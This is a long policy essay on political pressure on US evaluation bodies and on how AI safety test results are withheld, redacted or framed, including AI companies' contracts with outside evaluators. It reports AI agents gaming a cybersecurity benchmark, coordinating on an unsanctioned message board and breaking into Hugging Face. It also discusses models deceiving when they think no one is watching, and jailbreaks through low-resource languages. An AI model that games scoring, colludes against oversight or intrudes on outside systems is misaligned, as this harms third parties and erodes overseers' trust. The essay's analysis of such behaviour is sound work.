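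President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), on August 1, 2025, the day BLS reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* records that Trump called the numbers "rigged" but offered no evidence. The revision was unusually large and deserved questions, but BLS revises its figures every month as late replies come in from employers, and career staff compile them before the commissioner sees them.

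BLS announces the dates of its jobs reports far in advance, which is probably why nobody held this one back. The schedule did not protect McEntarfer, though, and the next commissioner knows what happened to her after a bad report. Trump eventually chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined BLS in 2015, and the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 in August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Appointing a career economist is some evidence against the worst fear, that Trump would install someone to change the figures.

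### Which legal protections held

The administration argues more broadly that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. The democratic case for this is serious, because voters can't hold a president responsible for officials the president can't dismiss. But the same power lets a president fire evaluators for what they find.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court largely accepted the administration's view and ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The next day it declined to hear the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). The Court has protected Federal Reserve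 governor Lisa Cook for now, but a new law that let presidents fire the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics only for misconduct would probably fail in court.

Career staff fared better. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld the civil service law that lets the government remove such employees only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond (Furman 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). The case concerned a prosecutor, but the same law covers millions of federal workers. The ruling is one district court's decision, and it concerns firing a person. Most of the IES staff who left involuntarily were laid off when the department cut their positions, so a department that can't fire an evaluator over a report may still be able to abolish the evaluator's office.

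The clearest success was in the dispute over research money. Congress had set an amount and a date, so a judge could see that the budget office was withholding the funds and could act while they were still available. The inspectors general were also covered by a clear rule, but the judge in their case treated its violation as a missed 30-day notice, which wasn't enough to get their jobs back.

No president can fire the comptroller general, who heads GAO, so the threat to GAO came through an appointment. The last comptroller general's term ended in December 2025. By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders and committee members recommends at least three candidates to the president. The previous search took more than a year, but in November 2026 members got 24 hours to suggest names (Heckman, 2026, *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*). Trump then nominated Eric Ueland,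 Vought's deputy. The commission never met to discuss candidates, according to Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that handled the nomination.

The committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 on December 1, the same day GAO published its criticism of the IES cuts. *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Ueland had promised not to be "a stooge" or "a lackey", and that 540 former GAO employees had written to object to the process. They warned that if one party sees GAO's leader as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss." The full Senate hadn't voted by early December, and Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping the nomination out of a group vote, according to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026).

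If the Senate confirms Ueland, the 15-year term and the protection from dismissal, which were meant to keep presidents from controlling GAO, would keep a president's ally in charge of it. These rules protect whoever holds the job, so GAO's independence also depends on how that person is chosen.

### Comparing institutions without a trial

No country has randomly assigned different designs to its evaluation bodies. Britain's auditors may publish freely because of their legal protections, or because ministers expect Parliament and the newspapers to punish interference. Governments that tolerate criticism are also more likely to set up strong auditors. In a comparison between countries, the effect of the surrounding politics would then look like an effect of the auditors' design.

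The American events allow a somewhat better comparison, because one administration challenged several bodies within two years and under the same courts. But it chose its targets, and may have started with the easiest ones or those that annoyed it most. Trump never tried to fire the comptroller general, perhaps because the rule against it worked, or perhaps because the comptroller general's term was about to end anyway.

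Researchers could count critical reports from each inspector general's office before and after the January 2025 firings. If the count fell in the offices whose inspectors general were fired but held steady in the two cabinet agencies that kept theirs, that would suggest the firings had suppressed criticism. The evidence would be weak, since there are only two agencies for comparison and Trump may have spared their inspectors general because they were already less critical.

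A single case can show that a protection isn't enough, but it is less useful for showing how much the protection helps. The IMF's evaluators had a separate reporting line and still lacked documents, and IES had the right to publish and still lost its studies. To measure how much either protection helps in an ordinary year, someone would have to count the findings that came out because of it, which is difficult because officials rarely say they would have hidden a report if the law had let them.

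## AI safety results that were withheld or played down

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems misbehave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST never published the report they wrote.

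### The NIST report

The researchers attacked four products: Meta's language model Llama, a modeling platform called Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which now belongs to Cisco. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products disclosed personal data or offered guidance for cyberattacks.

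The total of 139 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed or how serious each success was, so the details would have been more useful. The exercise also tested NIST's own framework of AI risks, which includes disinformation and unhealthy emotional bonds with chatbots, and participants found some of its categories too vague to apply. Those complaints could have helped with the revision of the framework that the Trump administration called for in July 2025.

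One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out. The participant notes that it was January 2025 at the time and tells readers, "draw your own conclusions".

All the evidence about motive comes from anonymous sources. Several people told WIRED, whose story The Decoder summarizes, that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the officials were guessing what the new administration would dislike, and it didn't have to ask them to do anything. One participant suspected political hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests that the problem began before the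 change of president.

NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment. Suppression is the most likely explanation for NIST withholding a finished report, but showing it would take an email or a dated decision. Security could have been a legitimate reason, since a list of 139 working attacks would help attackers, but nobody seems to have claimed it. It would also justify withholding only the attacks, which NIST could have sent to the four companies while publishing the rest.

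### The order to stop publishing

NIST also houses the government's main unit for testing AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

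The center used to publish some of its work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest the center ran with partners to find new attacks on AI models. The center also published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1 | The center publishes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
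| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI and security |
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told the center to pause its public reports |
| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let the center publish where possible |
| August | The White House finalizes its framework for testing models but doesn't release it |
| November 8 | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research |
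| November 24 | The center publishes draft guidance on test methods |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring dangerous cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

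The order doesn't direct the center to stop publishing, and it provides for sharing the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The instruction to stop came separately, and is known only through the Journal's unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays their account that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave it. The sources said it was a pause while the government put the order into effect, prompted by worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order was assigning a new group to do work the center already did, so a dispute over who should do that work may have played a part. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

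The halt is better documented than the instruction. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started asking why in August. That description was slightly too broad by the end of the month, when the center asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). The center can evidently still publish guidance on how to run tests, but it has stopped publishing the results for particular models.

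A pause for implementation was a reasonable explanation in June but a weaker one by November, three months after the White House had finalized the framework.

### How much the public lost

The center said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. It had not necessarily published them all, so much of its work may have been private before anyone ordered a halt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models but didn't provide for public transparency. The public therefore relied on the center's willingness to publish.

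The halt also means that readers can't tell whether a model did well or badly, because the agency publishes no results at all. If developers can still mention their own government tests, those whose models did well will do so, and the others can blame the secrecy rules for their silence.

Nobody has identified a particular finding that officials wanted to bury. The instruction covered model assessments in general, including future ones whose results nobody knew yet, and the administration had good reason to like the center's known reports on DeepSeek. This is some evidence against suppression, but a general ban also hides any unwelcome results the center already had, and outsiders can't check whether there were any.

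The testing framework is secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House still hadn't released it. Gary Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and got 132 pages, which revealed very little. In November, the national cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

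Congress hasn't done much better. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026)). Her complaint was about the department in general and didn't mention the center. As a member of the minority party, Lofgren can't compel an answer alone, whereas the British committee that wanted the report on disability benefits could order NatCen to hand it over.

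### The center's new reporting line

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people still at the center, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about their account. If they are right, the center's model testers now answer to the officials who decide AI policy, although the center's formal position in the Commerce Department hasn't publicly changed.

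Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months, and the one before lasted only days. A unit that weak may not have been able to publish much anyway, so staff departures could explain some of the silence.

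### The case for secrecy

The usual security argument for withholding a test report is that it can help attackers. The prompts that got past a model's safeguards and test questions about making weapons can help them, but an editor can remove that material.

A better argument for withholding a result is that the result itself can be dangerous. Suppose testers find that one freely downloadable model is far better than its rivals at finding flaws in hospital software. Even if they cut every flaw, prompt and test question from the report, criminals would still learn from it which model to download. The developer can't recall the copies people already have, and hospitals may need months to fix their systems.

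Classified testing also lets the government use what it knows about real attacks and weapons. The NSA can write a more realistic test than a university can, but perhaps only if it keeps the test secret. If the agency published the score that makes a model "covered", a developer could tune a model to fall just below it.

The order also relies on companies volunteering their models for testing. A company may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if it expects the government to publish the model's failings a month later. If publication leads companies to refuse testing, neither the public nor the government gets any results.

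### What redaction could and couldn't do

The critics mostly accept that some details are dangerous. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, agrees that the government shouldn't publish anything that could help with an AI-powered cyberattack. But it sees no reason to hide how a covered model is defined or the criteria for judging one, and argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" would be enough. Secrecy can also hurt companies. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and outsiders had no good way to judge whether the danger justified the order.

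Senator Budd, a Republican, took a similar position in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. The letter praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the center be free to publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). It said the center had published its findings on DeepSeek so that companies and researchers could avoid unsafe Chinese models, which secret results wouldn't help them do.

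ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, explains how partial disclosure could work. Evaluators would be as open as possible by default, but would give trusted governments and the developer more detail than the public.

| Sensitive material | Why evaluators might withhold it | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about weapons or cyberattacks | The questions and answers contain dangerous instructions | How they wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples |
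| Prompts that defeated the safeguards | Attackers could copy them | A general description of the testing |
| Other test questions | Developers' models could learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test | A small part of the set |

The post is part of a series by an international network of government testing bodies. The American center belongs to this network and wrote the report template that the post recommends.

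This answers the argument about manuals, but not the one about the hospital software. Delaying a result like that until hospitals have patched their systems makes more sense than redacting it. But few results are like that. A finding that a model's safeguards work well, or that the model is no better than last year's at cyberattacks, gives criminals little help. The government could set a rule in advance for which results it will delay and for how long, and publish the others.

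The scheme is voluntary, so developers have less reason to game the threshold: a company that wants to avoid a review can decline it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA, which both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. These centers have secure buildings and don't take developers' money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes but would be a poor safeguard against a sponsor that wanted to suppress a finding. Jake Taylor, who set up the American center and now runs an AI company, calls for public, understandable benchmarks in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026).

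### Britain's institute still publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and has kept publishing. In July 2026, a month after the American halt, it announced guidance on good testing practice in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its website also has a report on trends in the most advanced models.

Developers still work with the institute, even though it publishes. In 2025 OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and test models with no guardrails, according to CyberScoop. This access was highly sensitive, so OpenAI's cooperation is evidence against the idea that developers will work only with evaluators that keep their findings secret. One company's cooperation in one year doesn't prove that publication never deters developers.

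The comparison is limited because the British institute has about eight times the money and could publish a lot while still holding back its worst results. Checking for this would require a list of every test the institute has run. Still, the institute shows that a government can protect dangerous details without ending publication altogether.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Companies also describe their own failures, and an outside report can show what those descriptions leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did this on their own to steal solutions to the problems.

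OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from the testing group METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used an unsanctioned message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. Roughly 700 of them coordinated on goals that none could have reached alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

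OpenAI and the investigators agree that the agents cheated and that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, but their accounts point to different fixes. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, OpenAI could fix the problem by storing solutions where agents can't reach them. But the investigators described agents that already had a cheat and spent days trying to get it accepted, which suggests that they were trying to get the score. Better storage wouldn't change that, so OpenAI would have to ask why its training produced agents that pursued the score so hard. The message board is a separate problem, because a test that assumes agents are isolated can't measure what 1,200 of them can do together.

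OpenAI gave its first account before METR had found anything, so it would be unfair to call that account a reframing of METR's finding. Companies often know little in the first days after an incident, which makes the later accounts a better comparison. OpenAI also published its own report, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had followed the story, thought the biggest revelation in the outside report was the scale of the agents' activity. So outsiders apparently supplied the most alarming detail even after OpenAI had had time to investigate.

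OpenAI gave the investigators access, and their report came out about six weeks after the attack, so this case doesn't show suppression. But OpenAI chose the week that counted as the incident. If the agents had behaved similarly before or after that week, readers would have to learn about it from another source. OpenAI could also remove material from the report, though the investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

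### Attacks on the evaluators

After the investigation, some critics singled out individual evaluators at METR and other groups for their ties to effective altruism, Maria Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a threat to human survival. Critics also complained about ties to AI companies. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR.

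The two complaints imply opposite biases. An evaluator who thinks AI may kill everyone might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends or family at the company might play it down. Both complaints could be true of the same person, but they can't both explain why the report on Hugging Face would be wrong, and Curi doesn't mention anyone identifying an error in it.

METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses payment and the most obvious conflict, but not the possibility that evaluators hope to work at these companies one day or don't want to embarrass their friends. The Canadian guidance would have evaluators disclose such relationships, which is sensible because readers can then decide how much they matter. People in the field say that it has always been small and that former company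 staff make good testers. They're probably right, but people with these ties would have a reason to say so even if it weren't true.

A reader can reasonably trust METR's interpretations a bit less because of its staff's views. But how many agents used the message board is largely a question of fact, and OpenAI has the records and could correct the number. D.A.R.E.'s president also attacked researchers' motives, and their findings held up.

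Curi writes that some unnamed White House officials and AI executives see the existing testing groups as too close to the companies. So far the public evidence shows only that people have made this complaint, not that anyone has discounted METR's findings because of it.

### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate figures. A model's score on a dangerous task depends on whether testers disabled its safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests and filters that block its answers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed leading companies' safety disclosures and found that the companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. The results they reported were often too vague to inform policy.

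Suppose testers put the same dangerous biology questions to two imaginary models and record how often each gives a correct, usable answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 80% | 5% |
| Safeguards on | 2% | 2% |
| Attackers get past the safeguards half the time | 41% | 3.5% |

Model A can answer most of the questions but usually refuses, while Model B can't answer most of them. If the developers report only the second row, the models look equally safe. The difference in ability matters once someone gets around the safeguards, steals the model or retrains a downloadable copy. The last row assumes that half of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed, so Model A's figure is the average of 80 and 2.

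Reporting only the first row is misleading in the other direction. It makes Model A look very dangerous, although ordinary users almost never get a dangerous answer from it. A critic trying to stop its release could quote the 80 percent figure, and a developer trying to sell it to biologists might quote the same figure as proof of its skill.

The 2 percent figure also depends on how hard the testers tried. An afternoon of testing might give 2 percent and a month might give 20 percent, so readers need to know how long the testers worked and what help they had.

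Bowen and colleagues want developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what the public sees. The security argument applies here, because a thief could use a high score with safeguards off to choose which model to steal. But the public would then rely on the government to say whether a developer had left something out of a reassuring figure, and the American center isn't currently publishing results.

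Readers also need to know the size of the test. In the Canadian guidance's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent. If the next version scores 87, the developer can fairly say that the test shows no clear change. With 5,000 questions, each interval would extend only about one point either way, and the developer could no longer fairly say that. The coaching minister made the same argument about sample size, but here the sponsor wants the difference to be too small to count.

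### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, can be a sound reason to discount a good result.

Suppose testers put a model through 1,000 situations in which it could deceive its users, and it never does. Taken at face value, this means the true rate of deception is very likely below 0.3 percent. But if the model's written reasoning shows that it suspected a test in 960 of those situations, only the other 40 provide much evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Zero deceptions in 40 runs is compatible with a rate as high as 7 percent.

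Even that may be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

If a model deceives users in 50 of 1,000 test runs, its developer could dismiss the result by saying that the model recognized the situation as artificial and was playing along. This argument has some merit, because some test scenarios are so contrived that a model might respond to them as it would to a request for fiction.

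The testers can check the developer's objection by comparing the runs. If the model deceived users in 20 of the 400 runs where it suspected a test and in 30 of the 600 where it didn't, the rate is 5 percent either way, so suspicion doesn't explain the deception. If all 50 cases came from the 400 suspicious runs, the result supports the objection, and the testers should try again with more realistic scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because the scenarios that make a model suspicious may also give it more reason to deceive.

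The excuse is also weak because a model that thinks it is in a test can still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently knew they were being scored, since they were trying to fool the scoring system, but they broke into a real company. Taylor notes that systems from Anthropic and Meta also hacked outsiders' systems during tests last summer.

None of these accounts describes a developer dismissing a bad result because the model was suspicious, so this is a risk and not yet a documented practice. A developer could guard against it by deciding before the test how many runs in which the model is suspicious would make the result unreliable, and applying that limit whether the model does well or badly. Without a fixed limit, the developer could accept a clean result with 960 suspicious runs and reject a bad one with 400.

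## What AI companies let outside evaluators see and publish

Evaluators need a model's written reasoning to find out whether it treated a task as a possible test, but developers usually keep that reasoning private. Evaluators get access by signing a contract that also governs what they may publish. OpenAI's terms became noticeably looser between 2025 and late 2026, but they still gave outside evaluators less than its chief executive had promised.

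### Publishing with permission

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI reviewed it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that the cuts hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR described the arrangement more fully that November in its report on another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post". METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes that it considered a problem. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal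 oversight.

In the same month, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would have needed permission to tell readers about the approval requirement.

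METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, still under the approval rule. It reported catching the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR usually estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. For this model, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR didn't trust either number. OpenAI approved the publication of these findings, which suggests that it used its power lightly. But the public sees only the reports that OpenAI has approved, so we can't tell whether it ever blocked one.

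METR had already tried a different order of work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose, but they did not control the conclusions of the public version, which METR wrote afterward.

### The September pledges

Nolan (2026) reported on September 12, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called "employee-like access" a great idea and pledged to provide it too. Details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had recently come out, so both men had reason to offer something substantial.

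Six days later, Anthropic explained what it meant by such access in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

In late September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". It committed them to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This promise is much weaker, because a company could keep it by hiring one firm for one narrow test.

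OpenAI had meanwhile published its own principles for this work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles would give companies time to fix problems before evaluators published their findings, and would let companies ask for redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI named the first evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo Research and METR, they were Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them.

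| Evaluator | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run |
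| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks, and no publishing about internal-only models |

Goodfire's agreement differs from the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. Such work may make models safer, but it gives the public less of a check on the company. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that refuses that much money probably values its independence, but it still has a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

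#### Access, staff and payment

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published account of an evaluator's terms. From early December, Transluce staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They also get selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so OpenAI can refuse a reasonable request but will have to explain why.

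METR's access is narrower because it covers a single training run, but deeper because METR can test versions of the model saved during training and search OpenAI's monitoring records. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again.

Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks before giving outsiders access to an unreleased model, but a company could reject its toughest critic on security grounds without having to give details. Transluce could reduce this risk by publishing the number of people OpenAI turned down.

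Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations either, but it accepts free model access from companies. It can afford this because it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer all its evaluators payment that never depended on the results.

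#### Redactions and Apollo's right to explain them

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitoring misses a third of a model's attempts to get around its controls. Under the clause, OpenAI couldn't cite embarrassment as a reason to remove that conclusion. It could still ask Apollo to cut the description of which attempts the monitoring missed, and it might have a good reason, since attackers could use that information. Readers would then have an alarming conclusion they couldn't check. OpenAI could also have mixed motives, because the most damaging evidence about a safety system is often confidential too. The clause wouldn't stop it from requesting the removal of embarrassing evidence if it could give another plausible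 reason.

That is why the second half of the arrangement matters more. Apollo can explain how a redaction affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also describe the general conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and says is essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the 2025 contract that kept its own terms secret, an evaluator might have had to publish a thin report without explaining why. Apollo can write that it couldn't assess one of its four questions because OpenAI withheld the records. Readers still don't see the records, but they know not to mistake the missing assessment for a clean result.

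Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees the report early and can request redactions, but Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

#### What employees tell the evaluators

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

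An engineer might mention over lunch that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks. The engineer could be wrong, or could be describing a planned repair, so it is reasonable to want corroboration, as auditors do. But Apollo can get it only if OpenAI confirms an embarrassing fact about itself or if the fact is in records that OpenAI has agreed to show. If OpenAI doesn't confirm it and Apollo can't see the records from those two weeks, Apollo can't publish the finding.

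OpenAI also approves a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is probably the worst clause in the agreement, because the employee most likely to have bad news and to seek out an evaluator is one the company didn't think to put on the list.

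#### Disputes, repairs and cooling-off periods

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if that process isn't enough. A dispute can therefore go beyond the managers whose work is under review, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation settles it.

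OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before announcing it, and publishing a working attack immediately would be reckless. A fixed period works like the comment-only clauses in social research. But if the period lasted until the company finished its repairs, a slow company could delay publication of a finding almost indefinitely.

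The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, so that they have less reason to please a future employer. A two-year wait might stop someone from using an evaluation to win a job at the company, while a three-month wait would only inconvenience them. Transluce doesn't include a cooling-off period in its own list of terms.

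### A flaw in an internal model

Transluce's tightest restriction is the ban on publishing about internal-only models. Suppose its staff run 500 scenarios on a released model and an internal one, each requiring the model to report honestly on work that went badly. The released model lies once, and the internal model lies 60 times, or in 12 percent of scenarios. Suppose also that OpenAI's own test missed this because it checked only whether the work was finished. The ban would still prevent Transluce from publishing the internal model's result.

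| Who | What they learn |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both results, and the blind spot in its test |
| The Safety and Security Committee | Both results, in the complete and unredacted findings |
| The public | That the released model lied once in 500 scenarios, and that Transluce tested an internal model but can't publish the results |

The public would see an accurate, reassuring figure of 0.2 percent but not the more important result. As with the American testing center's halt, readers could infer nothing from the silence, because the ban covers good results too.

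Transluce could try to use its right to tell readers that the restrictions had affected its conclusions. If it said so only after finding something bad, readers would come to treat the statement as a warning, and OpenAI could object that Transluce was revealing an internal model's results. If it said so in every report, readers would learn nothing from the statement.

If OpenAI released the model in March without fixing it, customers would be using a model with a flaw the company had known about for weeks. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 and might then be able to test the released version and publish the results, depending on the timing and on terms the two sides haven't settled.

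In the meantime, the outcome would depend on the committee. In 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, to oversee safety in developing and releasing models (*An update on our safety & security practices* (2024)). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the company's directors are allowed to consider only its mission, not investors' profits, in safety decisions. Another campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card*, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board. Kolter appears to be one of the two who don't.

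A committee with the full findings could delay the model's release, which would do more good than a newspaper story. But Transluce's terms don't require the committee to act or to tell anyone what it decided. If it accepted the finding and did nothing, only insiders would know.

There is a decent case for the ban on publishing results about internal models. Unfinished models often have flaws that the company will fix before release, and a company that expected press coverage of each flaw might not let outsiders test them. Publication could also show competitors what an unreleased model can do. However, a model can hurt people before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A better rule might delay publication for a fixed time, say six months, with no delay for a model that has already harmed someone outside the company.

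### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce says the access it gets under its agreement "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four credible partners, but thought the program clearly fell short of Altman's pledge.

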